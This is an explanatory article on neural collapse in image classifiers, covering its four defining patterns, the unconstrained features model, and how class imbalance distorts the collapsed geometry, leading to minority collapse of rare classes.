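# Practical uses of neural collapse: class-imbalanced training, transfer learning and out-of-distribution detection

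## What is neural collapse, and how is it measured?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in a neural network classifier when training continues long after it has fitted its training data. The network's internal representations of each class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out into a highly symmetrical arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named the pattern and measured it across 21 pairings of network and dataset. Much of the later research is about why it happens, with a smaller part on whether it has practical uses.

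### The classifier and the end of its training

A typical image classifier has two parts. The first contains nearly all the layers and maps an input $x$ to a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, called the last-layer features. The second is a single linear layer with a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. The network predicts the class with the largest score $\langle w_k, h(x)\rangle + b_k$. The linear layer can only divide the feature space with flat boundaries, so the earlier layers have to produce features that flat boundaries can separate by class.

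Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training example correctly, because the network can always give the correct label a higher probability. Training can therefore continue after the training error reaches zero, in what Papyan and colleagues call the terminal phase of training. They set its start at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes) because mislabeled examples in several datasets sometimes keep a network from reaching 100%.

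Their experiments covered three network families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet). They trained 480 networks for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data), using stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. For each pairing of network and dataset, they kept the learning rate that gave the lowest final test error. Every class had the same number of examples, which required cutting down MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet.

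### The four patterns

Write $\mu_k$ for the mean feature vector of class $k$ over the training examples, and $\mu_G$ for the mean over all classes. Two covariance matrices summarise the spread within classes and between them:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,k}\,(h_{i,k}-\mu_k)(h_{i,k}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{k}\,(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top.$$

Neural collapse consists of four tendencies, where the arrow means convergence as training proceeds.

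- NC1, variability collapse. Features shrink to their class means: $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex ETF (simplex equiangular tight frame). The centred means approach equal length, $\|\mu_k-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_j-\mu_G\| \to 0$, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(K-1)$.
- NC3, self-duality. The classifier vectors line up with the centred means: $W^\top/\|W\|_F - M/\|M\|_F \to 0$, where the rows of $W$ are the $w_k$, the columns of $M$ are the $\mu_k-\mu_G$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the overall size of a matrix.
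- NC4, nearest class mean. The network's answer comes to agree with the class whose mean lies closest: $\arg\max_k \langle w_k,h\rangle + b_k \to \arg\min_k \|h-\mu_k\|$.

NC4 follows from the others. If features are measured from the global mean and $m_k$ is the centred mean of class $k$, the squared distance from a feature $h$ to $m_k$ is $\|h\|^2 - 2\langle h,m_k\rangle + \|m_k\|^2$. The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the last, so the nearest class mean is the one with the largest inner product with $h$. Under NC3, that class also has the largest score. Papyan and colleagues proved the stronger result that once NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best linear classifier under squared error and the classifier with the widest margin both satisfy NC3 and NC4.

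NC4 alone, however, is weak evidence of collapse. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,900 training runs, mostly of small image classifiers, in which NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the features had collapsed.

### The simplex ETF

The name is heavier than the object. A simplex ETF is a set of $K$ vectors of equal length, every pair at the same angle, with that angle as wide as it can be. To build one for three classes, take the unit vectors along the three axes of ordinary space and subtract their average, $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$, from each. The first becomes $(2/3,-1/3,-1/3)$ and the others are its rearrangements. Each has squared length $2/3$, and each pair has inner product $-1/3$, so the cosine is $-1/2$ and the angle 120 degrees. The three vectors lie in a plane and point to the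 corners of an equilateral triangle. The same recipe, with a rescaling to unit length, gives the general formula

$$M^\star = \sqrt{\tfrac{K}{K-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

whose columns are the vectors. Any rotation or change of scale leaves a simplex ETF a simplex ETF.

The widest angle that $K$ vectors can all make with each other has cosine $-1/(K-1)$. If $K$ unit vectors all have pairwise cosine $c$, their sum has squared length $K + K(K-1)c$. This cannot be negative, so $c \ge -1/(K-1)$, with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero.

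The angle between class means falls quickly toward 90 degrees as the number of classes grows. It is 180 degrees for two classes, about 96.4 for ten and 90.06 for a thousand. For ImageNet's thousand classes, NC2 therefore means little more than that the class means are nearly perpendicular and equal in length. Random directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space of a typical ImageNet ResNet are already perpendicular to within a degree or two, so for large $K$ the striking part of neural collapse is the shrinkage of variation within each class.

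### Two measures of shrinkage

Papyan and colleagues track NC1 with the quantity

$$\text{NC1 value} = \tfrac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right),$$

within-class spread divided by between-class spread. The symbol $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

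The other common measure compares two classes at a time. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define the class-distance normalised variance, or CDNV, of classes $i$ and $j$ as

$$V_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_i + \operatorname{Var}_j}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_i$ is the average squared distance of class $i$'s features from their mean. Averaging over pairs gives one number for a network. Both measures are ratios, and they need to be. A network could satisfy $\Sigma_W \to 0$ by shrinking all its features towards zero without separating anything. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) makes a related point: the original variability collapse only requires the within-class variance to vanish, and the relative version follows once the class means are properly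 normalised and far apart, as under NC2.

For example, if three class means of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each class has standard deviation $s$ along both axes, then $\Sigma_W = s^2 I$ and $\Sigma_B = \tfrac12 I$, so $\Sigma_B^{+} = 2I$. The trace of $\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}$ is $4s^2$, and dividing it by the number of classes gives an NC1 value of $4s^2/3$. This is 0.12 at $s = 0.3$ and 0.0012 at $s = 0.03$. Each class has variance $2s^2$ and any two means are a squared distance of 3 apart, so the CDNV is $2s^2/3$, half the NC1 value.

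That hundredfold drop in NC1 barely changes accuracy. If the three clouds are Gaussian, about four points in a thousand are closer to a wrong mean than to their own at $s = 0.3$, and practically none are at $s = 0.03$. Most of the change in NC1 happens after almost all the points are already classified correctly.

The two measures can also differ widely. Suppose the same three classes live in 512 dimensions, the usual feature size of a ResNet on CIFAR10, with spread $s = 0.03$ in each. The NC1 value stays at 0.0012, because the pseudo-inverse drops the 510 directions in which the means do not differ. The CDNV includes the spread in all 512 and rises to about 0.15. A linear layer trained on plentiful data can leave out the extra directions, but class means estimated from three or four examples carry noise from all of them. The CDNV is therefore the more natural measure when labels are scarce.

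Neither measure has an agreed cut-off, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the literature has no rigorous criterion for when collapse has occurred. In real training runs the values level off above zero, and their scales differ between measures and vary with architecture and dataset. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each value with the one at initialisation and with the lowest seen in any run. A network described as "collapsed" is best read as more collapsed than some comparison.

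### Why the collapsed arrangement minimises the loss

The usual explanation for why a simplex appears without being built into the training procedure starts from a drastically simplified model. It ignores the inputs and all the layers except the last, and treats every last-layer feature vector as a free variable that the optimiser can move anywhere. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, named this the unconstrained features model. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied a version that caps the average squared length of the features and classifier vectors. They proved that with equal class sizes, every optimum is a simplex ETF. They also used the model to predict minority collapse, in which the classifier vectors of rare classes merge when class sizes differ greatly.

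Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, replaced the caps with penalties, which is closer to how people train networks. For $n$ examples in each class their objective is

$$\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i} \mathcal{L}_{CE}(W h_{k,i} + b,\, y_k) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2,$$

where $H$ collects all the features and $y_k$ is the label of class $k$.

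With $W$ and $b$ fixed, each feature vector appears in its own term of the sum. That term is a convex loss plus a strictly convex penalty on the vector's squared length, so it has exactly one minimum. The model represents each example only by its label, so two examples of the same class have identical terms. Their feature vectors are therefore the same at the minimum, which is NC1.

The intuition behind NC3 is that a classifier vector and its own class's feature can reach a given score with shorter lengths when they are aligned. The loss depends on $W$ and $H$ only through the scores, while the penalty grows with the length of the vectors. For given lengths, the inner product of the two vectors is greatest when they are parallel.

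The angles between the class vectors remain to be derived. If all classifier vectors have length $a$, all features have length $c$, and the two sets are parallel, the score for the correct class $k$ exceeds the score for class $j$ by a margin of $ac(1-\cos\theta_{jk})$, where $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the two classes' vectors. Cross-entropy falls as the margins grow. Because it is convex and the classes carry equal weight, equal margins give a lower loss than unequal ones with the same average. The average cosine between different classes cannot go below $-1/(K-1)$, and the simplex reaches that bound for every pair, with margin $acK/(K-1)$. The penalty then fixes the scale. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022), a review of this theory, also covers versions without a penalty, in which only the directions converge to the collapsed pattern.

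This is only a sketch, but Zhu and colleagues give a proof. If $p \ge K$, every global minimum has the collapsed form. If $p > K$, every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle with a downhill direction, so gradient descent from a random start will almost surely not get stuck. They concluded that the final layer need not be trained, since its end state is known in advance. They froze it as a simplex ETF and reduced the feature dimension to the number of classes, which cut memory use by over 20% on a ResNet18 with no loss of accuracy. Such a frozen final layer is called a fixed ETF classifier.

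The justification for leaving inputs out of the model is that large networks can fit nearly any features to nearly any data. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training networks on randomly generated labels, and collapse still appeared. The result supports the model, but it also shows that training features can collapse even when a network has learned nothing about the labels of new images.

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) lists later theoretical results for wide networks trained end to end and for ResNets and transformers, but notes that existing theory describes the collapsed end state and leaves its onset poorly understood. Not every optimiser produces full collapse. Zhu and colleagues saw collapse with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, and took this as a sign that the algorithm matters little. Zhao and colleagues also tested AdamW, a common variant of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the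 weights instead of through the gradient. On FashionMNIST, a small ResNet ended with an NC1 value of 0.04 under Adam and 0.20 under AdamW, and the misalignment measured by NC3 was 0.29 under Adam and 0.78 under AdamW. In other runs, AdamW reached very low values for NC1 and NC2 while NC3 still failed. Some of the four patterns can therefore occur without the others, so a result about "neural collapse" may concern only one of them.

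### Which examples, and which classes

All of these measures are averages over examples, so what they mean depends on which examples are used. Train collapse is measured on the training examples, and test collapse on unseen examples of the same classes. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) argue in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that confusing the two had muddled the debate about whether collapse helps a network generalise.

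Hui and colleagues also split test collapse into a strong and a weak form. Strong test collapse would send every new image to the point of its correct class. This cannot hold for every size of training set, because ten training images would then be enough to yield the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse only requires each new image to land on one of the $K$ points, whether or not it is the correct one. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the relative spread of the training features fell towards zero, but the spread of the test features levelled off well above zero under either definition. As they raised the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000, test features became more tightly clustered and training features less so, at least after the finite amount of training they used.

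Galanti and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion, that collapse does generalise to new examples. Much of the disagreement is over which quantity goes to infinity. Their theorem bounds the CDNV on unseen examples by the CDNV on training examples plus error terms, which typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ examples per class, so the bound can be small when there is plenty of data. Hui and colleagues hold the data fixed and let training time grow, so the error terms never vanish. Both can be right, but Hui and colleagues' setting is the relevant one for someone with a fixed dataset.

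In transfer learning, where pretrained features are used for new classes, source collapse means collapse on the pretraining classes, and target collapse means collapse on the classes of the later task. The unconstrained features model gives no reason to expect target collapse, because the network never received the target labels. Hui and colleagues give an example where source collapse is clearly harmful. In it, a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into "animals" and "objects", with five kinds in each. If every image were mapped to one of two points, no classifier built on those features could exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten kinds.

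### Coincidence and cause

This geometry might be useful in three ways. Models might classify rare classes more accurately if training spaced them as evenly as common ones. If pretrained features form tight clusters, a simple classifier might be able to learn new classes from a few labeled examples. And if the features of familiar inputs are close to $K$ known points, an input whose features are far from all of them may belong to none of the classes, which would help with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

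Collapse and a benefit are easy to find together, but this is weak evidence that one causes the other. During a single training run, the loss falls, the margins widen, collapse deepens and, in most of the 2020 experiments, test accuracy rises slowly, so all of these correlate with one another. Comparisons between networks can also be confounded. For example, stronger weight decay lowers the collapse measures but also shrinks the weights, and either change could cause a difference in performance.

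An intervention changes the degree of collapse while holding as much else as possible fixed. Zhao and colleagues trained a small ResNet on MNIST with an optimiser between Adam and AdamW, keeping the total weight decay at 0.0005 and varying only the share that passed through the gradient. As that share rose, the measures of NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that discourages collapse, $\mathcal{L}_{CE} - \lambda \cdot \text{NCC}$, where NCC sums a CDNV-like ratio over all pairs of classes. Minimising this loss favours spread-out classes whose means lie close together. After a brief dip, NCC rose for the rest of training, and the angles between class means moved away from those of a simplex. Training and validation accuracy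 stayed level with those of the ordinary network.

In these two settings, stronger collapse was not needed for good accuracy on balanced data. Testing whether it helps with rare classes, transfer or OOD detection requires a separate intervention for each, and it is difficult to change collapse without changing something else. The fixed ETF classifier, for example, imposes the simplex angles, but it also gives every classifier vector the same length and freezes the final layer. Any of these three changes could explain an improvement on rare classes, and a comparison with an ordinary trained layer would not show which one did. A comparison with a frozen layer of equal-length vectors at other angles would isolate the effect of the simplex angles.

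## What happens to the geometry when some classes have few examples?

The simplex ETF depends on the classes being symmetric, including in size. Few datasets have classes of equal size unless someone has trimmed them. In Places2, a collection of scene photographs, the largest categories have about eight times as many images as the smallest. In OntoNotes, a text corpus for tagging parts of speech, the ratio can exceed one hundred. Fang and colleagues used their layer-peeled model to predict that such imbalance can make the rare classes' classifier vectors merge. No one had yet reported this effect, called minority collapse, in a trained network.

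### From the model to real networks

Fang and colleagues took the simplest kind of imbalance, with $K_A$ common classes of $n_A$ examples each and $K_B$ rare classes of $n_B$ each. The imbalance ratio is $R = n_A/n_B$. When the classes are unequal, the model has no simple closed-form solution, so they rewrote it as a convex problem whose unknowns are the inner products among the class means and classifier vectors. The size of this problem depends on the number of classes, not the number of examples, so a computer can solve it with little computation at any ratio.

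With ten classes, the average angle between the rare classifier vectors shrank as $R$ rose from 1 and reached zero at a finite ratio $R_0$. At that point the vectors also had about the same length, and they stayed merged at all higher ratios. The vectors for the common classes could still be far apart. Minority collapse matters in practice because a network in this state gives every rare class the same probability whatever the input. The threshold $R_0$ was lower when the caps on vector length were tighter and when fewer of the ten classes were rare. The finite threshold is a numerical finding, since the theorem proves merging only as $R$ goes to infinity.

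They then trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, making three, five or seven of the ten classes common and the rest rare. Each common class kept all its training images (6,000 in FashionMNIST, 5,000 in CIFAR-10), and each rare class kept a random fraction $1/R$ of its images. In every setting the rare classifier vectors drew together as $R$ rose, and they merged at a lower $R$ when more of the classes were common. ResNet-18's rare vectors merged fully only at extreme ratios. With seven common classes, this happened at $R = 5{,}000$ on CIFAR-10 (one image per rare class) and $R = 3{,}000$ on FashionMNIST (two images per rare class).

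For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, the model's curve and the network's curve reached a cosine of 1 at almost the same ratio, under two strengths of weight decay. This is good evidence for the model, but Fang and colleagues set the model's two caps from the weights of the trained networks, so the match does not show that $R_0$ can be calculated before training.

### The pull and the push on a classifier vector

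The gradient of the cross-entropy shows where the imbalance enters. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss averaged over all $N$ training examples, and $p_k(h)$ the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for an example with features $h$. Gradient descent on the loss moves the classifier vector $w_k$ in the direction

$$-N\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i}\bigl(1-p_k(h_{k,i})\bigr)\,h_{k,i}}_{\text{pull from class } k} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq k}\sum_{i} p_k(h_{j,i})\,h_{j,i}}_{\text{push from the other classes}}.$$

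Each example of class $k$ pulls the classifier's weight vector for that class towards the example's features, and the pull is stronger when the network is unsure of the label. Examples of other classes push the vector away from their features, more strongly when the network wrongly favours class $k$.

Suppose that seven classes have 5,000 examples each and three have 50. A rare class's vector is pulled by its own 50 examples and pushed by the other $7 \times 5{,}000 + 2 \times 50 = 35{,}100$. A common class's vector is pulled by 5,000 and pushed by 30,150. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so at the start the total pull on a rare vector has a weight of roughly 45 and the total push roughly 3,510. For a common vector, the weights are roughly 4,500 and 3,015. Nearly all the push on the three rare vectors comes from the same 35,000 common examples, so it drives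 all three in the same direction.

However, the push from the common examples fades once the network classifies them confidently, because $p_k$ is then close to zero on them. The class counts alone therefore do not determine where training ends. Without the penalty on vector length, 50 examples would be enough to separate one rare class from another.

Take the penalised version of the unconstrained features model, with strength $\lambda_W$ for the classifier vectors and $\lambda_H$ for the features. At a minimum, the penalty balances the pull and push, so $N\lambda_W w_k$ equals the right-hand side above. Write this condition for two rare classes $a$ and $b$ whose vectors are almost equal, and subtract one from the other. Every example now gives $a$ and $b$ nearly the same probability, so the push from the common classes cancels and leaves

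$$N\lambda_W\,(w_a-w_b)\;\approx\; n_B\,(h_a-h_b).$$

The balance condition for the features, treated in the same way, gives $N\lambda_H(h_a-h_b)\approx w_a-w_b$. Together these two conditions require $N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H \approx n_B$ for a small gap between the classes to hold steady. If $n_B$ is larger, the gap grows. If it is smaller, the penalty closes the gap faster than the rare examples can open it. The rare classes therefore merge when

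$$N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\;\geq\;\sqrt{n_B}.$$

The common examples affect this condition only through $N$. Since the loss is an average, each additional common example reduces the weight of every rare one, while the penalty stays the same. With enough common examples, separating two rare classes lowers the average loss by less than the extra vector length adds to the penalty.

This argument covers only small gaps. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, proved that the same inequality is the exact threshold for the full problem. With $n_B$ and the penalties fixed, they restated it as a condition on the ratio:

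$$R \;\geq\; \frac{1}{K_A}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H\,n_B}} - K_B\right).$$

They tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With 100 images per rare class and $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H} = 0.005$, the formula predicts merging at 300 images per common class with five common and five rare classes, and at 433 with three common and seven rare. Merging occurred in the trained networks at the predicted points. The theory was less accurate about still stronger penalties, under which all ten classes should collapse to a single point. The networks reached this state at weaker penalties than predicted. With three common and seven rare classes, they collapsed at a penalty between 0.0086 and 0.0094, while the theory predicted 0.0102.

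In these runs, merging occurred at an imbalance ratio of only between three and five, whereas in the networks of Fang and colleagues it required ratios in the hundreds or thousands. The ratios differ because Hong and Ling penalised the last-layer features directly and heavily and, for this test, switched off ordinary weight decay so that the network would match the theoretical model. Their result confirms the theory under its own assumptions, which are quite different from the conditions of ordinary training.

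### Without a penalty, the classes stay apart

If the penalties shrink to zero, so does the left side of the inequality, and no finite ratio can satisfy it. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) had already derived the geometry in this limit by finding the shortest classifier vectors and features for which every training example's correct class scores at least 1 above every other class. The solution is the simplex ETF when the classes are equal in size, and a less symmetrical arrangement called simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI) when they are not.

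Under SELI, the correct class scores $1-1/K$ and every other class scores $-1/K$ for every training example, so rare and common classes have the same margin of 1. Let $Z$ be the matrix of these scores, with one row per class and one column per example. Its singular value decomposition $Z = V\Lambda U^\top$ determines the lengths and angles of the classifier vectors, whose inner products are the entries of $V\Lambda V^\top$, and of the features, whose inner products are the entries of $U\Lambda U^\top$. Class sizes affect the geometry because a larger class has more columns in $Z$.

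When half the classes are common and half rare, the formula that Thrampoulidis and colleagues give for the cosine between two rare classifier vectors simplifies to

$$\cos(w_a,w_b)=\frac{s-2}{s+K-2},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{R+1}{2}}.$$

At $R=1$ the cosine is the familiar $-1/(K-1)$. With ten classes, the angle between rare-class vectors falls from 96 degrees to 70 at $R=100$, 48 at $R=1{,}000$ and 29 at $R=10{,}000$. It approaches zero only as $R$ goes to infinity, so under SELI minority collapse never happens at a finite ratio. The common-class vectors move slightly further apart, to about 98 degrees.

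The lengths change as well. At $R=100$ with ten classes, a common classifier vector is 2.4 times as long as a rare one, while the features of a rare class are 2.9 times as long as those of a common class. The total length being minimised includes every example's features, so lengthening the features of a rare class's 50 examples adds much less to it than lengthening those of a common class's 5,000. The rare classes' longer features make up for their shorter classifier vectors, so the margins are equal.

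Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST at imbalance ratios $R$ up to 100. The classifier vectors and features ended closer to SELI than to the simplex ETF. At $R=100$, however, they approached SELI slowly, and the features of the rare classes were the furthest from it. There are theoretical reasons to expect an imperfect fit. With more than two classes of unequal size, no penalty above zero gives SELI exactly, whereas with equal classes any penalty gives the simplex ETF unless it is strong enough to shrink the solution to zero. Gradient descent without a penalty has also not been proved to reach SELI. Existing theorems guarantee only that it heads towards a stationary point of the problem.

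### Which assumptions set the threshold

These results looked contradictory mainly because they apply to different amounts of regularisation. Thrampoulidis and colleagues noticed this and proved that with a small enough penalty, the rare classes stay distinct at any given imbalance ratio. If the same penalty strength $\lambda$ applies to both the classifier vectors and the features, their proof rules out merging while $N\lambda < 1/2$. Hong and Ling found the exact threshold, $N\lambda = \sqrt{n_B}$, where $n_B$ is the number of examples per rare class. The two results are consistent, but the earlier bound is too low by a factor of two with one example per rare class and by a factor of twenty with 100.

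Many networks pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two class means can be more than 90 degrees apart. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) solved the penalised model under this restriction in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*. In their solution, the class means are perpendicular at any imbalance, and only their lengths depend on class size. Each classifier vector is proportional to its class mean, scaled by the square root of the class size, minus the average of all the scaled means: $w_k \propto K\sqrt{n_k}\,h_k - \sum_m \sqrt{n_m}\,h_m$. When all classes are the same size, subtracting this average turns the perpendicular vectors into a simplex ETF.

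The threshold of Dang and colleagues applies to each class separately. Class $k$ loses its own direction, and its mean shrinks to zero, when

$$n_k \;\leq\; \frac{K}{K-1}\,N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H.$$

On long-tailed data, the classes therefore disappear one after another as the penalty rises, starting with the smallest. For ten classes, the threshold is 11% higher than Hong and Ling's because features here cannot be negative. Without that restriction, two rare classes can separate by moving in opposite directions along one axis, whereas non-negative features need an axis for each class, which requires more length.

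| Source | Features | What limits vector length | When rare classes merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Any sign | Caps on average squared length | Above a finite $R_0$ (numerical); proof for $R\to\infty$ |
| Thrampoulidis and colleagues | Any sign | A penalty that shrinks to zero | At no finite $R$ |
| Hong and Ling | Any sign | Fixed penalties | $N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\geq\sqrt{n_B}$ |
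| Dang and colleagues | Non-negative | Fixed penalties | $N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\geq\sqrt{n_B(K-1)/K}$ |

Class sizes also affect a cap and a penalty differently. Fang and colleagues' cap averages within each class first, so a class of 50 counts as much as a class of 5,000 and, for a given set of classes and caps, only the ratio $R$ affects the outcome. Hong and Ling's penalty adds up over all examples, so absolute numbers matter. If every class grows tenfold and the penalties stay fixed, $N$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n_B}$, which brings merging closer. If the penalties instead shrink in proportion to $1/N$, the arrangement moves back towards the simplex ETF as the data grow, but only at a rate of $1/\log N$.

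None of these formulas lets a practitioner calculate the threshold from ordinary training settings. With seven classes of 5,000 examples and three of 50, the rare classes should merge under Hong and Ling's inequality when $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ exceeds about 0.0002. Fang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with exactly these class sizes and a higher weight decay, 0.0005, but the networks reached 100% training accuracy, so their rare classes had not merged. The mismatch arises because weight decay constrains the features only indirectly, through the weights of the earlier layers. The effective $\lambda_H$ is unknown and may differ between architectures.

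The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues' summary of the VGG-13 experiments by Fang and colleagues, the minority classes merged only at an imbalance ratio above 1,000 when weight decay was 0.0005, but at a ratio of about 100 when it was 0.005.

More recent work treats the finite threshold as established. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) credits Hong and Ling with finding its exact value for two class sizes. The effect also occurs with losses other than cross-entropy. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that rare classes can merge in contrastive learning, which trains features by drawing similar examples together and pushing others apart. The paper's condition for merging is sufficient but not necessary, and may be far from the true threshold.

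### What survives the imbalance

Within-class shrinkage (NC1) does not depend on equal class sizes, and neither does the argument for it in the unconstrained features model. Hong and Ling tested this on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with class sizes of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. After 1,000 epochs, the logarithm of the NC1 value was near −10 for VGG-11, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, except for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, where it was about −6. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also saw NC1 fall during training at every imbalance ratio they tried.

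Class imbalance breaks the symmetry of NC2. Hong and Ling proved that classes of the same size still share one pairwise angle, so the arrangement splits into blocks, one for each class size. NC3 also fails in its original form, because in SELI the classifier vectors of rare classes no longer point along their class means.

NC1 can hold even after the rare classes have merged, with all their features shrinking to one shared point. Tight clusters therefore don't prove that a network can tell its classes apart, so measuring collapse on imbalanced data also requires checking the distances between class means. The CDNV is useful here because it divides the within-class variance for each pair of classes by the squared distance between their means, and would become very large for a pair that had nearly merged.

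Merging also prevents zero training error, because when several classes have the same classifier vector, the network can give the right answer for at most one of them. The training accuracies reported by Fang and colleagues fit this well. With three common classes and seven rare ones on CIFAR-10 at $R=1{,}000$, 35 of the 15,035 training images are rare, five per rare class. VGG-13 reached 99.80%, which is about 30 errors. If the network put all 35 rare images in the same rare class, it would get five right and 30 wrong.

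The network has enough capacity to memorise 35 images, but doing so would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the loss. The failure is also easy to miss in the overall training accuracy. With seven common classes and three rare ones at the same ratio, the rare images make up 0.04% of the training set, so a network could misclassify all of them and still pass the 99.9% accuracy that Papyan and colleagues used to mark the start of the terminal phase.

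### Does merging explain the errors on rare classes?

Fang and colleagues tested how imbalance affects accuracy by fixing each rare class at six images in FashionMNIST, or five in CIFAR-10, and varying the size of the common classes. Raising $R$ from 1 to 1,000 therefore only added common images, yet test accuracy on the rare classes fell. Since the rare data stayed the same, the imbalance itself must have caused the drop.

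It is less clear that merging was responsible. Merged vectors make rare classes indistinguishable from one another, but they do not make the network mistake a rare class for a common one. With three rare classes, a network that recognised every rare image as rare and always guessed the same one of the three would score 33%. On FashionMNIST at $R=1{,}000$, VGG-11 scored 17.0% and ResNet-18 scored 5.5%. The networks assigned many rare images to common classes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

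Rare-class accuracy also drops sharply well before the vectors merge. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five common and five rare classes, keeping the total near 25,250 images. The network reached zero training error on the rare classes at every imbalance ratio, which rules out merging. The angles below are SELI's predictions, and the test errors were measured on the trained network.

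| $R$ | Images per rare class | SELI angle between rare vectors | Test error, rare classes | Test error, common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,525 | 96° | 13.8% | 19.2% |
| 5 | about 840 | 92° | 41.1% | 11.3% |
| 10 | about 460 | 88° | 58.8% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 50 | 70° | 98.1% | 9.7% |

At $R=100$ the network classified all its rare training images correctly and got almost every rare test image wrong. The rare classes had fewer images at higher ratios, so the table doesn't separate the effect of imbalance from that of scarcity. The difficulty of the task matters too, since on MNIST the same network had a rare-class error of only 6.2% at $R=100$. Even so, merging can explain little of the rare-class error on CIFAR-10, because that error was already almost total at $R=100$. Fang and colleagues report similar figures for VGG-13 with three common classes and seven rare ones. Overall test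 accuracy was 30.9% at $R=100$, before any merging, and 28.3% when the network was trained without any rare images.

Minority collapse is therefore a poor explanation for rare-class errors at imbalance ratios of 100 or less under ordinary weight decay. The more gradual changes in the geometry are a better candidate. The common classes have longer classifier vectors at any ratio above 1, so the classifier tends to choose them when a test image's features fall between classes. Dang and colleagues also point out that the angles between the rare classes' vectors are smaller than those between the common classes' vectors, which leaves the rare classes a smaller share of the feature space.

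## Does imposing the collapsed geometry help rare classes?

Class imbalance distorts the simplex well before any rare classes merge, and accuracy on rare classes falls as this happens. Several groups have therefore tried to restore the symmetric arrangement by changing the loss, freezing the final layer or penalising angles that differ from the simplex's. Most of their methods raise accuracy on rare classes, but it is less clear that the geometry is the reason. Nearly all of them also give rare classes more weight in the loss, which can help by itself.

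The usual benchmarks have long-tailed training sets and balanced test sets. CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT are subsets of CIFAR whose class sizes fall exponentially, with a chosen imbalance ratio $R$ between the largest and smallest classes. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes of 5 to 1,280 images ($R=256$), Places-LT has 365 classes of 5 to 4,980 ($R=996$), and iNaturalist 2018 has 8,142 classes ($R=500$). Many papers separately report accuracy on classes with at most 20 training images, called "tail accuracy" below.

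### Copying the rare examples

Fang and colleagues, who predicted minority collapse, also analysed oversampling, which repeats each rare example in the training set. With $R$ copies of each, every class has the same weight in the loss. The copies don't change the cap on feature length in their layer-peeled model, because the cap uses an average over the examples in each class. The problem is therefore the same as the balanced one, and its optimum is a simplex ETF. In their experiments, oversampling also spread the classifier vectors of the rare classes apart and raised test accuracy on those classes.

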